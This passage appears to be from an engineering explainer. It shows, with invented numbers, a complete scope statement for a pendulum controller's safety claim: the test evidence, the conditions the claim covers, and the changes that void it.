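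A complete statement for the pendulum might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> Controller 2.4 keeps the pendulum within one radian of upright for 5 seconds in at least 99% of runs, with 95% confidence. The claim covers runs that start at rest from an angle distributed uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, on rig B with its present motor and 1 kg rod, indoors, with nobody touching the rig. Version 2.4 includes learned model 7, a margin of 0.46, a torque limit of 7 and the solver settings on file. The pendulum stayed within one radian of upright for 5 seconds in all 459 independent test runs. The test plan allowed up to five versions, with new runs for each. The residual stayed within the margin in 448 of the 459 runs.

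Eleven misses in 459 runs support a coverage above 95%, so the margin was large enough for most runs but too small to cover 99%.

Any of these changes voids the statement until the engineer has new evidence:

- a different model, margin, gain, torque limit, state estimator, solver setting or fallback
- starting states from a different distribution, or runs longer than 5 seconds
- a different motor or rod, or wear that changes how the rig responds
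- people or machines that touch the rig or react to it
- a sixth version, or a retest of an earlier version outside the plan
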